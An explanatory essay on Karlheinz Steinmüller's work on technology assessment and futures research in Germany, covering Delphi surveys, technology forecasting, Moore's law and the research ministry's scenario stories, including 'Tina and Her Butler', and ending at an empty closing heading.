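# Karlheinz Steinmüller on technology assessment and futures research in Germany

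## Steinmüller, the Gelsenkirchen institute and the two fields

Karlheinz Steinmüller (born 1950) is a German physicist, philosopher, science fiction author and futures researcher. He has written a report on how people forecast new technologies (1997), scenarios for the German research ministry (2002 to 2008) and studies of unlikely events for European bodies. All of this work lies between technology assessment and futures research. Technology assessment (Technikfolgenabschätzung, or TA) is the systematic study of what a technology may do to society and the environment, usually to advise decision-makers. Futures research (Zukunftsforschung) is the reasoned study of possible, probable and desirable futures, whether or not they centre on a technology. Steinmüller lists technology assessment among his specialities but calls himself a futures researcher, and he has had to work out how far the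 two fields are compatible.

### From ecosystem models to futures research

Steinmüller comes from Klingenthal, a small town in the Vogtland, then in East Germany. He studied physics in Chemnitz and Berlin, received a diploma in theoretical solid-state physics in 1973 and then studied philosophy at the Humboldt University. His doctoral thesis, *Die Maschinentheorie des Lebens* ("The Machine Theory of Life"), deals with attempts to explain living things as mechanisms. His English *Short CV* dates the doctorate to 1976, but his *Biographische Daten und Publikationen* gives 1977.

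From 1977 to 1982 Steinmüller worked at the Central Institute for Cybernetics and Information Processes of the East German Academy of Sciences. Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and societies. He built computer simulations of systems in which ecology and economy interact, mainly farmland, and worked on the theory of population dynamics. Futures research had grown out of much the same methods. According to the historian Elke Seefried, in *Zukünfte. Eine kurze Geschichte der Zukunftsforschung seit 1945* (2017), cybernetics gave the early futures researchers in the West their theoretical basis. The idea was to model a system with its feedback loops, run the consequences of a decision through the model, and steer accordingly. Steinmüller had therefore spent five years on the kind of modelling that futures researchers favoured before he held a post in futures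 research.

He then left research and from 1982 worked as a freelance writer, publishing novels, stories, radio plays and essays with his wife, Angela Steinmüller. In 1991 he joined the Sekretariat für Zukunftsforschung (SFZ), a futures research institute in Gelsenkirchen, as a researcher and project manager. He became a founding partner of the foresight company Z_punkt in 1997 and its scientific director in 2001, when his time at the SFZ ended. Z_punkt works for large, mostly German firms and for public bodies such as ministries and the European Commission. Since 2010 he has also taught in the master's course in futures research at the Freie Universität Berlin.

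### The Sekretariat für Zukunftsforschung

Rolf Kreibich founded the SFZ in 1990 and directed it, according to a tribute to him in IZT's *Zukunftsforschung im Spannungsfeld von Visionen und Alltagshandeln* (2022). He had been president of the Freie Universität from 1969 to 1976. In 1981 he had set up the IZT in Berlin, which he was already running when he founded the SFZ. The IZT's full name, Institut für Zukunftsstudien und Technologiebewertung, includes both futures studies and the evaluation of technology.

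Steinmüller's work at the institute best illustrates its tasks. He researched the methods of futures studies and the history of thinking about the future. He also wrote scenarios, which are consistent pictures of one possible future or of the path to it. Some dealt with biomedicine and others with the information society, and his *Short CV* also lists scenarios for Russia. These dealt with a country a few years after the Soviet Union had dissolved and did not start from a particular technology, so an institute for technology assessment would have had little reason to take them on.

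*Wirklichkeitsmaschinen. Cyberspace und die Folgen* ("Reality Engines. Cyberspace and its Consequences"), which Steinmüller edited in 1993, lies much closer to technology assessment. Its title shares the word *Folgen* (consequences) with the field's German name, *Technikfolgenabschätzung*. Nine researchers wrote about virtual reality at a time when enthusiasts hailed it as the medium to end all media, but the equipment fell far short of that promise. They covered its technical prospects, its applications, its social effects and the philosophical question of how artificial worlds might change people's concept of reality. The book differs from a usual assessment in that it was written for general readers rather than for a parliament or ministry with a decision to make. Few people had worn a headset in 1993, so the contributors had to reason about the consequences of a technology that most of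 its future users had only read about. The year before, Steinmüller and Klaus Burmeister had edited a volume on what futures researchers can learn from science fiction.

The institute put considerable effort into examining the state of its own discipline. *Beyond 2000* (Kreibich, Steinmüller and Zöpel 1997), number 20 in the SFZ's series of workshop reports, covered the new challenges facing futures research. The third editor, Christoph Zöpel, was a Social Democratic politician. In 2000 the same three edited *Zukunftsforschung in Europa*, a survey of the field from Spain to Finland. In eleven papers, European futurists from universities and corporate think tanks described their own organisations, projects and methods. The editors added an outline of the field's history in Europe and a directory of about 40 organisations. Contributors describing their own work were unlikely to report that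 a method had failed, but the volume was a useful guide to who was doing futures research in Europe at the turn of the century, and for whom.

### How the two fields took hold in West Germany

Futures research was the first of the two fields to emerge, and its early proponents were very confident. Seefried traces it to the Cold War think tanks of the United States, above all the RAND Corporation in California, and to West German politicians who had come to see planning as modern. The Zentrum Berlin für Zukunftsforschung, formed in 1968 with the space engineer Heinz Hermann Koelle as its first chairman, offered politicians computer models for almost any area they needed, including research, education, energy, transport and cities. It wrote expert reports for the planning department of the Federal Chancellery in 1969 and 1970. The models disappointed because political decisions depend on many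 things that nobody states openly and that cannot all be quantified, and the centre was competing in every policy area with people who knew that area better.

Koelle's centre belonged to a current that Seefried labels empirical-positivist, whose members believed that modern techniques could produce objective knowledge of the future. Its most eloquent West German spokesman was Karl Steinbuch, a professor of communications engineering in Karlsruhe, who expected teaching machines to replace many schoolteachers. The physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker was closer to a French, philosophical tradition in which thinking about futures was partly an art. Robert Jungk and the political scientist Ossip Flechtheim represented a critical current, shaped by the New Left and often by its members' experience of persecution or exile under the Nazis. They held that knowledge of the future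 is also a means of domination, and that citizens should therefore design futures from below.

The confidence disappeared between 1970 and 1972, before the first oil crisis. Environmental concern entered the field, and the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972) predicted collapse unless the world changed course, using the kind of computer model that the planners admired. In Seefried's account, the lasting result was the insight that the future is open and cannot be known objectively.

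Technology assessment had a slower start. In 1973 a working group of the Christian Democrats in the Bundestag, then in opposition, unsuccessfully proposed an office for evaluating technological developments. When the Christian Democrats returned to government in the early 1980s, they became hesitant about the idea, and the Social Democrats, now in opposition, took it up. Parliament finally got a small assessment office, the TAB, in 1990, after seventeen years of debate in plenary sessions, committees and special commissions of inquiry. The office had two million marks a year. Eichener, Heinze and Voelzkow call this a minimal solution in *Von staatlicher Technikfolgenabschätzung zu gesellschaftlicher Techniksteuerung*.

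They explain the delay by weak demand. German lawmakers seldom regulate technology in detail. Instead, they write phrases such as "state of the art" into a statute and leave private associations of engineers and standard-setters to define them. The administrative rules for the equipment safety law, for instance, contain more than 1,600 standards from the German standards institute, DIN. Having handed these decisions to others, parliament feels little need for advice on them. This explanation is persuasive but incomplete, because the exchange of roles between the parties suggests a simpler reason as well. The office was meant to strengthen parliament's control over the executive, and whichever party held the executive lost its enthusiasm for the office.

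Meanwhile the two fields had been sharing work. Cuhls, Dönitz and colleagues (2024), most of them researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research in Karlsruhe, report in their history *Foresight* that many foresight studies of the 1970s and early 1980s were carried out under the name of technology assessment. Work on the future of science and technology then declined, and picked up again around 1990, when Germany repeated the national foresight exercises that Japan had pioneered. Steinmüller moved to Gelsenkirchen during this revival, a year after the SFZ and the TAB were founded.

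### Steinmüller as the field's historian

Steinmüller has told this story himself, in a four-part history of German futures research that began to appear in 2012. The series ran in the first issues of the *Zeitschrift für Zukunftsforschung*, the field's first specialist journal on the German market since *analysen und prognosen* closed in 1981. The first part covers West German futures research up to about 1970, and the second continues to unification in 1990. The third covers recent developments and the present state of the field, and the fourth, titled "Rise and Decline of Prognostics", covers East Germany.

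Seefried also places the break at 1970, based on the change in the field's themes and expectations. The two accounts complement each other on East Germany. Seefried notes that scientific work on the future intensified in the socialist states too during the 1960s, driven by the Marxist-Leninist belief in progress and by the technological race with the West. Steinmüller, in *Futures Studies in the European Ex-socialist Countries*, describes what held it back. The "bright communist future" was a key term of official propaganda, and the party had little use for open-minded inquiry into the future because it believed it already knew how history would end. A discipline of forecasting could therefore develop as an aid to planning, but there was always some tension between it and the political system.

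Other researchers now rely on his account. Cuhls and colleagues cite the fourth part for their statement that foresight as such did not exist in East Germany, where deterministic planning was part of state policy. His own involvement matters more in the third part, which covers years in which he worked at the SFZ and helped to found Z_punkt. He writes there as a witness as well as a historian, and he has a stake in the field whose present state he judges.

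### Where one field ends and the other begins

Under the official German definitions of technology assessment, assessors must analyse a technology, evaluate it and prepare action. The research ministry's definition, which Eichener and colleagues quote, covers describing the scientific and technical facts, analysing effects and consequences, and evaluating new technologies and their alternatives. A Bundestag commission of inquiry added the social conflicts that a technology creates and the options for improving it or the way people use it. Eichener and colleagues doubt that the evaluation can ever be purely scientific, because any verdict on a technology depends on whose interests count. A committee of experts advising the ministry had conceded in 1989 that assessors must state their criteria openly, but it still trusted scientific debate to settle the evaluation. Eichener and colleagues think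 this leaves open who gave the scientists a democratic mandate.

Futures research has the same difficulty, and its definition reflects this. Kreibich's definition, in IZT's *Zukunftsforschung* (2022), describes the field as scientific work on possible, desirable and probable developments, the options for shaping them, and their preconditions in past and present. The field starts from the principle that nobody can fully determine the future, and it always includes normative and communicative elements as well as analytical ones. This conception is much closer to Jungk's than to Steinbuch's.

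Technology assessment and futures research thus both involve looking ahead and making value judgements, but they differ in where they start. An assessor starts with a technology and traces its effects, normally for a client who has a decision to make. A futures researcher may start with a country, a city or a way of life, and treat technology as one influence among several.

In his 1997 report Steinmüller placed technology foresight (Technikvorausschau) between futures research and technology assessment as a third activity. It is reasoned and checkable knowledge about how technologies may develop, from first research to wide use. He held that it can equally be counted as part of either field. This makes sense because the development of technology is part of the future, and nobody can assess the consequences of a device without some idea of what it will be able to do and how many people will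 have it. He excluded social, ecological and cultural consequences from foresight in the strict sense. By that rule, the 1993 book on cyberspace begins as foresight, with the technical prospects and the applications, and stops being foresight when the contributors turn to society and the concept of reality.

The limit is useful in practice because it separates predictions of what engineers will probably achieve from judgements about whether anyone should welcome it. It is harder to maintain in forecasts of wide use, which depends on whether people accept a technology and therefore on the consequences they see or fear. Seefried points out that civil nuclear power was uncontroversial in Europe in the 1950s and 1960s. A forecaster of that time who left public reaction to others would have badly overestimated how many reactors West Germany would build. Forecasting diffusion requires at least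 a rough assessment of consequences, just as assessing consequences requires a forecast.

Armin Grunwald, a physicist and philosopher in Karlsruhe who became head of the Bundestag's assessment office in 2002, draws the line between the two fields differently. He counts research on technology futures, meaning the pictures of coming technology that circulate in public debate, as technology assessment whenever its purpose is to advise politics and society. He stresses that such pictures exist only in the present and are made from present knowledge, assumptions and wishes. An analyst can examine those ingredients but cannot compare the picture with a future that has not happened. Steinmüller would agree that the future is open, and his demand that foresight be checkable also concerns the reasons behind a statement. The two disagree about where assessment starts. Steinmüller separates the fields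 by subject, with the development of a technology on one side and its social, ecological and cultural effects on the other. Grunwald would already assess the forecast, because it can influence funding and policy long before the technology works. For Steinbuch's teaching machines, foresight in Steinmüller's strict sense would cover whether they could be built, by when, and how far they might spread. An assessor who follows Grunwald would also examine what the prediction took for granted about schools and how it was affecting education policy before the machines were built.

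## The 1997 report on forecasting new technologies

Steinmüller gave his account of technology foresight in *Grundlagen und Methoden der Zukunftsforschung* ("Foundations and Methods of Futures Research", 1997), the SFZ's workshop report number 21. Two of its chapters, on expert surveys and technology foresight, deal with how hard it is for ministries and firms to decide years ahead which research to pay for. Even the people who know a technology best are often wrong about when it will arrive and who will use it.

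### When a technology can be forecast

Steinmüller's main rule is that a technology's predictability is low during basic research, rises as the work approaches a finished product, and falls again as the product spreads.

In basic research, nobody yet knows whether an effect can be put to use, so any date for an application is close to a guess. By the time a company is developing a product, its engineers know the principle and have a budget and a prototype, so they can say fairly reliably what the device will do in three years. Once the product is on sale, its success is harder to predict because it depends on buyers, competitors and regulators. In 1970, the American telephone company AT&T opened a commercial service in Pittsburgh for its working video telephone, the Picturephone. It had planned for a mass market but attracted only a few hundred subscribers.

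Steinmüller defines foresight as covering a technology from first research to wide use, but forecasts are reliable only for the middle of that range. They are most useful to a company planning its next model. A research ministry is more interested in the early and late stages, because it pays for basic research and has to deal with technologies that millions of people use.

Steinmüller names four sources of error: discoveries, combinations of technologies, the time horizon and public funding. Discoveries are the most obvious. In 1986 two physicists at IBM's laboratory near Zurich found a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at a higher temperature than most of their colleagues thought possible. No one forecasting power transmission in 1985 could have allowed for it. In 1987 many forecasters erred in the other direction and promised loss-free power lines within a few years.

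Failing to foresee a combination of technologies is a harder mistake to avoid, because each technology may develop much as its specialists expect. The smartphone combined mobile radio, touchscreens, satellite positioning and small digital cameras. Specialists in any one of these could have forecast their own field well and still not foreseen the smartphone. Organisers of large expert surveys usually sort their questions by field, which makes this mistake more likely.

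A longer time horizon makes every other kind of error more likely. Suppose an event that would overturn a forecast has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any one year. The forecast then has a 74 per cent chance of lasting ten years (0.97 to the power of 10), but only a 22 per cent chance of lasting fifty. The real yearly chance is unknown and surely varies from field to field, but for any plausible value, the forecast's chance of lasting falls steeply over time.

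When a technology depends on public funding, politicians partly determine whether forecasts about it come true. In 1969 American space planners offered President Nixon a programme that would have landed people on Mars in the 1980s, but the White House and Congress cut the space budget. Funding can also make a forecast come true, when a ministry learns that experts expect a breakthrough and pays for the research that produces it. A forecaster's record is therefore hard to score in any field that depends on public money.

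### Moore's law as a test

Computer chips are unusually well suited to forecasting. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the interval to two years. The popular version of Moore's law uses an interval of 18 months. Steinmüller used the law to forecast a thousandfold gain by 2015.

Steinmüller's figure of a thousandfold gain by 2015 is too low by a factor of four if he was counting from 1997, when the report appeared. At 18 months per doubling, the 18 years from 1997 to 2015 allow twelve doublings, or a factor of 4,096. His figure fits a start in 2000, since ten doublings take 15 years and give a factor of 1,024.

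It nevertheless came closer to what happened. Intel's Pentium II of 1997 had 7.5 million transistors, and the company's largest server processors of 2015 had about 5.6 billion, roughly 750 times as many, which means the number doubled every 23 months. This comparison overstates the growth because it sets a desktop chip against a much larger server chip, so the true factor for similar products was even further below 4,096. Over 18 years, shortening the doubling time from 23 months to 18 makes the forecast more than five times as large.

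Steinmüller also expected the growth to level off within 20 to 30 years, or between 2017 and 2027. It has slowed, but whether it has levelled off depends on whether one counts transistors per piece of silicon or per processor. Nvidia's leading data-centre chip had 21 billion transistors in 2017. Its Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion, spread over two pieces of silicon that work as one. The number per piece of silicon rose about fivefold in seven years, doubling every three years. The number per processor rose almost tenfold, close to Moore's pace of 1975. Steinmüller was right that engineers would find it harder to shrink components, but they kept the totals rising by joining chips together, an example of his second source of error, the combination of technologies.

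Chips are also a special case because manufacturers used Moore's law as a timetable, and few other industries have been organised around a single curve. Chipmakers and their suppliers agreed on what each generation should achieve and invested accordingly, which helped make the forecast come true.

### How a Delphi survey works

Most technologies have no such curve, so forecasters have to ask people, usually through a Delphi survey. The RAND Corporation developed this method in the late 1950s to predict how new technologies would affect warfare, according to *Kann Delphi nur Zukunftsforschung?* (2024), an essay by the health researchers Homberg, Hirt and colleagues.

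The organisers write short statements about possible developments and send them to specialists, who answer anonymously. The specialists might give the year in which they expect each statement to come true. The organisers work out the median and spread of the answers, report both to the same people and ask them again. Anonymity keeps a famous professor from swaying the others, and the second round lets participants correct a hasty answer. According to IZT's *Delphi surveys*, organisers choose participants for their competence and willingness to cooperate, without trying to make the panel representative. The results therefore don't measure the opinion of a whole profession, and another panel might have given different dates.

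The Fraunhofer institute in Karlsruhe ran the first large German survey for the research ministry, which published it in 1993. The researchers reused the questionnaire from the fifth Japanese survey so they could compare answers from the two countries. Steinmüller writes that the survey had more than 1,600 statements. This appears to be too high but, if so, the error does not affect his argument. The Japanese questionnaire contained 1,149 statements in 16 fields, and the German version had almost exactly as many.

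A translated questionnaire also reflects the priorities of the country where it was written. German and Japanese researchers chose the topics together for the smaller 1995 survey, the Mini-Delphi.

### Consensus and accuracy

Fred Woudenberg, a Dutch researcher, reviewed the evidence on Delphi in 1991 and found nothing to show that it was more accurate than other ways of collecting expert judgement. Participants did move towards agreement, but he attributed this mainly to pressure to conform, because people who saw the group's answer adjusted their own to match it.

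For example, suppose five experts date a breakthrough to 2005, 2008, 2010, 2015 and 2030. The organisers report the median, 2010, and in the next round the most sceptical expert changes 2030 to 2016 while the others keep their dates. The range has shrunk from 25 years to 11, although nobody has learned anything about the technology. If the breakthrough comes in 2030, the only expert who was right has given up the correct date because of the survey, and the group looks more certain of a wrong one.

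Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments again in 1999 and found more support for the method. Delphi groups did better than a simple average of individual answers in twelve studies and worse in two. They also did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one. But most of these experiments asked students questions whose answers the researchers could look up, such as quantities from an almanac. Woudenberg's doubt remains reasonable for the different task of a specialist predicting the date of a breakthrough 20 years away.

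Steinmüller replies to Woudenberg that the value of a Delphi survey lies in the discussion it starts. He gives up the claim to accuracy that made the method attractive to RAND and to the planners of the 1960s. Even if every date in the survey turns out to be wrong, the results can be useful because a ministry that reads them may notice that its engineers and energy experts expect quite different things, and ask why.

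Homberg and colleagues give this reply some support. In their view, futures researchers use Delphi to explore a range of possible futures, while health researchers use it to agree on a common standard. In one German survey on energy in 2040, for example, 350 experts judged the likelihood and timing of 56 statements, and the organisers showed each sector's answers separately. In a study of depression that does not respond to treatment, 61 participants worked towards a definition that future clinical trials could share. The depression researchers needed agreement because trials are hard to compare if each defines the illness differently. In the energy survey, agreement would have been of little use unless it was also correct. Homberg and colleagues chose their four examples by taking the first suitable search results, so the examples illustrate the contrast but do not show how common it is.

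The defence is limited, however, because, as Homberg and colleagues themselves say, decision-makers use Delphi results in futures research to set priorities, including for funding. An official who moves funds to a field because experts expect a breakthrough there in 2010 is relying on the date, so a lively discussion among the experts does not make up for a bad forecast.

The classic Delphi procedure is also not very good at producing discussion. *Das ExpertInnen-Delphi* (Aichholzer 2002) describes Delphi as essentially a fairly tightly structured process of group communication, but participants who receive only a middle value and a spread have little to discuss. Newer versions correct this. In an argumentative Delphi, participants see the reasons others have given, usually sorted by frequency, and can change their own answers at once, but a large panel soon produces more arguments than anyone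 has time to read. In a group Delphi, the organisers invite the experts to a workshop, where small groups with changing members have to agree on a judgement and defend it. The experts come to understand their disagreements better, but they lose the protection of anonymity.

In 1997 Steinmüller defended the Delphi method against the charge that it does not predict well. His 2023 article on the "classic" Delphi discusses practical challenges from the perspective of foresight, and he draws on decades of experience to advise people on how to run such surveys properly. Kerstin Cuhls's introduction, *The Delphi Method*, published the same year, reports that online surveys with instant feedback are gaining ground.

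### One path or several

Steinmüller's main objection to technology forecasting, whatever the method, is that most studies assume technical development follows one fixed path. The forecaster's task is then to predict how far along that path society will be in a given year.

Delphi statements encourage this assumption. An expert asked when a device will arrive can answer early, late or never, but cannot easily say that engineers might solve the same problem in a different way. In 1900, for example, American manufacturers built steam, electric and petrol cars, and petrol cars were the smallest group. A survey on the future of steam cars might have produced careful dates for better boilers and wider use, but it would have left out the important uncertainty about which of the three types would win. That depended on fuel supply, roads and production methods as well as engines.

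The objection matters for technology assessment. If technology could develop along only one path, an assessor could warn parliament about the consequences and suggest how to soften them, but could not recommend a different technology. The German research ministry's definition of assessment includes evaluating alternatives to a new technology, which makes sense only if development can take more than one course. Scenarios, the other main subject of the 1997 report, let an author describe several such courses side by side.

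Steinmüller had a chance to follow his own advice in *Die Zukunft der Technologien* (Steinmüller and Steinmüller 2006), a book for general readers written with his wife. It covers 16 fields and describes emerging technologies for 2010, 2020 and 2050. For each field he adds a "plus ultra" on what else might be possible. He wanted to soberly assess which visionary technologies had a real chance and which would remain utopian for at least a century.

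The dates fit his rule about the time horizon. The nearest was only four years away, and many of the products due by then would already have been in development. The speculation is labelled separately. The year 2050 is harder to defend, because it was 44 years off. The book gives a single picture of each field for that date, which is what he had criticised in other people's studies. Steinmüller and Steinmüller compensate for this towards the end of the book with long-term scenarios under the heading "diverging technology paths". These scenarios come after the field-by-field chapters, although choices between competing technologies also arise within each field.

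### Forecasting AI, and forecasting with it

Steinmüller had already applied his doubts about long horizons to artificial intelligence in 1997. In a footnote he objected to the fifty-year forecasts of Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec had predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. He estimated the brain's computing power and extrapolated the growth of computers to the point where machines would match it.

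Moravec's forecast has several weaknesses by Steinmüller's standards. It covers a very long period, follows a single curve, and depends on growth that Steinmüller expected to level off between 2017 and 2027. It also assumes that intelligence will appear once the hardware is powerful enough, although nobody knew in 1988 what software would be needed. These are good reasons to distrust the method, but they do not show that the date is wrong. Moravec's fifty years end in 2038, and progress in AI has made his forecast look far less extravagant than it did in 1997.

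Steinmüller returned to AI in a 2018 article on its promises and myths, and then considered what it might do for his own profession in *Kann Künstliche Intelligenz Zukunftsforschung?* ("Can Artificial Intelligence Do Futures Research?", Steinmüller 2022). The paper began as a talk in March 2021 to other futures researchers and to students and graduates of the Berlin master's course. He called it a speculative prompt, and the *Zeitschrift für Zukunftsforschung* published it with replies from readers.

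His short English summary, *The Electronic Pythia*, is named after the priestess who spoke the prophecies at Delphi. He writes that futures researchers at the time used AI only for some kinds of data analysis and horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of change. He describes three long-term scenarios. Researchers may keep using limited AI for particular tasks, with gradual improvements. They may work in teams with AI systems that act as powerful assistants. Or a true oracle may emerge that makes predictions and recommendations using information and procedures no human can grasp. He offers several courses of development and no date, and so avoids the fault he had found in other forecasts.

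The oracle would require general AI, which he considered hyped. He thought it was at best an open question whether AI could overcome its limits. For example, he argued that a system without a body and a place in the world has no access to common sense. But language models, which have no bodies, now handle a great deal of everyday reasoning, much of it learned from text. The lack of a body has not been the barrier he expected, though a body may still matter for some kinds of understanding.

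Even an oracle that worked would also fail Steinmüller's 1997 requirement that foresight be reasoned and checkable, because nobody can check reasoning that is beyond human grasp. People could still compare its predictions with events and trust it if its record was good. This might be enough for forecasts a few months ahead, where results come in quickly. It would help much less with a forecast for 2050, because people would have to act on it without knowing the reasons or the result.

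Steinmüller expects pressure to use AI, and suggests that future clients may demand that futures researchers rely on it heavily. In that case, he suggests, the audience's beliefs about what the tools can do will matter more than their actual abilities. West German officials bought computer models of the future in 1969 and 1970 on much the same basis. To keep such a client, a researcher may have to present a conclusion as the AI's work even where human judgement produced it, which will make it harder for the client to see which assumptions to question.

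## Scenarios in technology assessment and the research ministry's twelve stories

German technology assessors rarely used scenarios in the 1990s. Steinmüller reported in 1997 that of 205 documented technology assessment projects in North Rhine-Westphalia, the SFZ's home state, only two mentioned scenarios. The true number was probably higher, because a short project description may not list every method. But even if it were ten times higher, about nine in ten projects would not have used scenarios.

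### Three kinds of scenario

Steinmüller distinguishes three kinds of scenario and uses a study of biotechnology as his example. Surroundings scenarios describe the social, economic and legal conditions under which a technology will be used. For genetically modified crops, they might differ in how far shoppers trust the food industry. Technology scenarios describe how the technology itself may develop, and might differ in whether breeders achieve drought resistance. Action scenarios describe what may follow if a government or company takes a particular step, and might compare a ban, mandatory labelling and no regulation.

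The distinction helps clients see which uncertainties they can do something about. A parliament can choose between a ban and a labelling requirement, but it cannot choose how successful the breeders will be. Three scenarios of each kind would give 27 combinations, more than a committee will read. The scenario writers therefore have to pick a few, and their choice largely determines which futures the client thinks about.

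Citizens can help experts make that choice. In a project on energy supply in Baden-Württemberg, which Steinmüller discusses in the 1997 report, experts wrote three scenarios, while eleven citizens' forums produced 53. Three scenarios therefore seem too few to cover what residents wanted to consider, although many of the citizens' scenarios may have differed only in the share of one energy source. No government can plan for 53 futures, so somebody still has to group the scenarios and choose among them.

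The research ministry's stories went to the other extreme, with a single future for each subject.

### How the stories came about

*Welche Zukunft wollen wir haben?* ("Which Future Do We Want?"; Gaßner and Steinmüller 2009) collects twelve scenarios that the ministry funded between 2002 and 2008. Robert Gaßner was a researcher at the IZT, which published the book. The scenarios are normative and narrative. Each is a story about everyday life in a broadly desirable future, meant to start a discussion about goals. In one, a Chinese au pair learns how a German family looks after its health. Another takes place among the crowds and patrol robots at the Brandenburg Gate on New Year's Eve. The ministry wanted help directing its research policy towards future needs, and to try using stories to make fields of research concrete.

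For each story, a group of about 20 experts worked out the assumptions and contents and commented on the text. The experts came from research institutes, universities, companies, public administration and non-governmental organisations, and each group met one to three times. Eight future workshops supplemented the groups, and altogether nearly 400 people contributed to the twelve stories. In a future workshop, a format Robert Jungk helped to develop, participants criticise the present, imagine a utopia and then consider how to realise it. Gaßner and Steinmüller also ran future workshops for a dialogue process built around focus groups, where they shortened the last phase and took up topics that the focus groups had touched on but not explored.

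Most of the stories look about ten years ahead, and a few up to twenty. Gaßner and Steinmüller chose this horizon because in roughly that time basic research can find a practical use and investment in education can produce results. They allowed only technologies that experts considered possible in principle. They also ruled out political upheavals, ecological disasters and other wild cards, which are events judged unlikely but with very large effects if they happen.

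### From a headline to a story

Once the organisers have chosen the team, the subject and the year, the experts hold a workshop to collect "vision seeds", short ideas of something desirable. For the ministry's stories they invented headlines from the future, which quickly produced many ideas. They asked only afterwards which ideas were plausible, which were truly desirable and how they fitted together.

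Many seeds are metaphors. If someone proposes a "hospital on wheels", the writers look for the wish behind it, such as outpatient care and surgery close to home. They draft an outline for the whole group to approve, then a storyboard with the characters, their jobs and the order of events. Fitting every seed into the plot is difficult, and Gaßner and Steinmüller warn against sending the heroes on a mindless tour of all the inventions. Giving a character a job related to the subject often solves the problem.

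The experts and the client comment on the full draft, and the writers adopt what fits. Gaßner and Steinmüller advise against another workshop at this stage, because the participants might ruin the story by discussing it too much. This is sensible advice for producing a readable story, but it leaves a very small circle of writers to decide which of the group's ideas to keep. The ministry also had a chance to object to anything awkward before publication, whether or not it ever did. Both facts matter because Gaßner and Steinmüller attribute the stories' weight in research policy entirely to the collective process.

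The literary side of the method goes back to Steinmüller's project on science fiction, which he reported on in 1995. He argued that futures researchers could use the genre productively. Gaßner had made a similar plea in Steinmüller and Burmeister's 1992 volume. Steinmüller treats a science fiction story as a thought experiment: the writer assumes an innovation and follows its consequences through the lives of particular people. Scenario writers can borrow this method, but they must look for a plausible outcome where a novelist would prefer an exciting one. The ministry's stories keep science fiction's everyday detail and humour but leave out its catastrophes.

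A finished story can serve as the material for a one-day workshop with about 20 people. They read it at the workshop, because if they received it beforehand, some would study it carefully and others would barely look at it. Each person marks what they find attractive and what puts them off. The group sorts these reactions by theme and votes on their importance. Three or four smaller groups then take one theme each. They imagine ideal conditions, derive requirements for research and technology from their wishes, and sketch steps to meet the most important ones.

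Gaßner and Steinmüller welcome disagreement and regard a story that everyone agrees with as a problem. They report that one participant's dream can be another's horror. Experts who had helped write a story sometimes attended its workshop, but this made surprisingly little difference because everyone began by noting personal likes and dislikes.

### Tina and her butler

"Tina und ihr Butler" ("Tina and Her Butler"), the earliest of the twelve stories, is set in 2020. Tina is nearly 70, runs an agency for volunteers with her son and has a virtual butler named James. He manages her calls and calendar, controls the heating and other household equipment, compares prices and negotiates offers. When she leaves home, he speaks from her bracelet, which also monitors her health. Her granddaughter Viktoria rings to interview her for a school essay about life when grandparents were young, and Tina explains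 how people coped with lists of passwords and with telephones and laptops that did not share data.

The story assumes that computers understand speech well, that devices from different makers work together, and that people are willing to let a program learn their habits for years. It also assumes that older people remain active in work, clubs and politics. Tina and her friend Gertrude belong to a party that wants to stop the old from crowding out the young.

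The benefits are mostly social. A bedridden neighbour still runs his golf club's online forum, and Tina can work from home or on the road. When rain disrupts Gertrude's journey, her butler finds her a bus, but she hesitates and misses it. The characters also have reasons not to leave everything to the butlers. Dorothee, who lives next door, waters her own plants and goes offline on holiday. Gertrude earns money by checking her clients' electronic payments. A butler could do this, but some people want a human being to keep an eye on them.

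The risks appear mainly on the evening before James's remote maintenance, when Tina fears that he will not be quite the same the next morning. She must have him inspected every six months to keep her insurance against damage he causes, such as unwanted costs from a negotiation. She also wants to know whether someone has secretly installed illegal software that makes him recommend things she does not need. She therefore insists on a maintenance company with a named engineer whom she has met.

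By the real 2020, millions of people were talking to Siri and Alexa, but mostly to play music, set timers or ask simple questions. Software that could shop and book for its users reached the market only in the mid-2020s. Many smartwatches could already monitor a pulse by 2020. The makers of household devices were slower to cooperate, and released Matter, a common standard for connecting their devices, in 2022.

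Tina's unease about maintenance is the part of the story that came closest to later events. In 2023 users of the chatbot Replika described something like grief after its maker changed how it behaved. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and so many people protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. The writer Frederik Pohl thought good science fiction should predict the traffic jam as well as the car, and by this standard the story did well.

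The story did less well on who would control the assistant. In it, the threat comes from outsiders who tamper with James. Amazon, which makes Alexa, is also a shop, so it has an interest in what Alexa's users buy even if no criminal tampers with the assistant. The manufacturer also updates the program, so users do not choose an independent engineer to inspect it. Liability is still unsettled too. The European Union's revised product liability directive of 2024 treats software as a product, but it covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so Tina could not use it to claim compensation for a bad bargain.

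The largest difference between the story and the real year was the Covid-19 pandemic, which the writers had ruled out by excluding wild cards. The pandemic did more than any other event to move older people's social lives online. Video appointments with doctors, which Tina takes for granted, rose in Germany from a few thousand in 2019 to more than two million in 2020. At the end of the story, Viktoria plans to visit because the family photographs exist only on paper, and Tina suspects that Viktoria would not come if they were scanned. In the spring of 2020, officials were advising grandchildren not to make such visits.

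### Technology assessment "in der Nussschale"

Gaßner and Steinmüller suggest that a story of this kind can count as technology assessment "in der Nussschale" (in a nutshell). One reason they give is that characters who like or dislike a device reveal the values that go with it, both the maker's and the user's. The other is that a writer who has to fit an invention into somebody's day must think about its social and economic setting, and so notices consequences that a list of functions would not bring to mind.

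"Tina" supports the second reason. A technical description of James would probably have covered updates but left out a woman watching for a strange turn of phrase. The margin notes, such as "liability for agents", also identify questions a full assessment would have to address.

But raising a question is only the start of an assessment, even by the research ministry's own definition. The story doesn't estimate how often butlers cause damage, what they cost or how people manage who cannot afford one. Nor can a reader tell which parts rest on research and which the writers invented for the plot. The story is closer to a list of questions for an assessment than to a small assessment. In the methods appendix, Gaßner and Steinmüller claim only that a story can be a small assessment in the ideal case. The workshop adds some of the missing evaluation, but the participants have only a day and no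 new data.

### One desirable future and its alternatives

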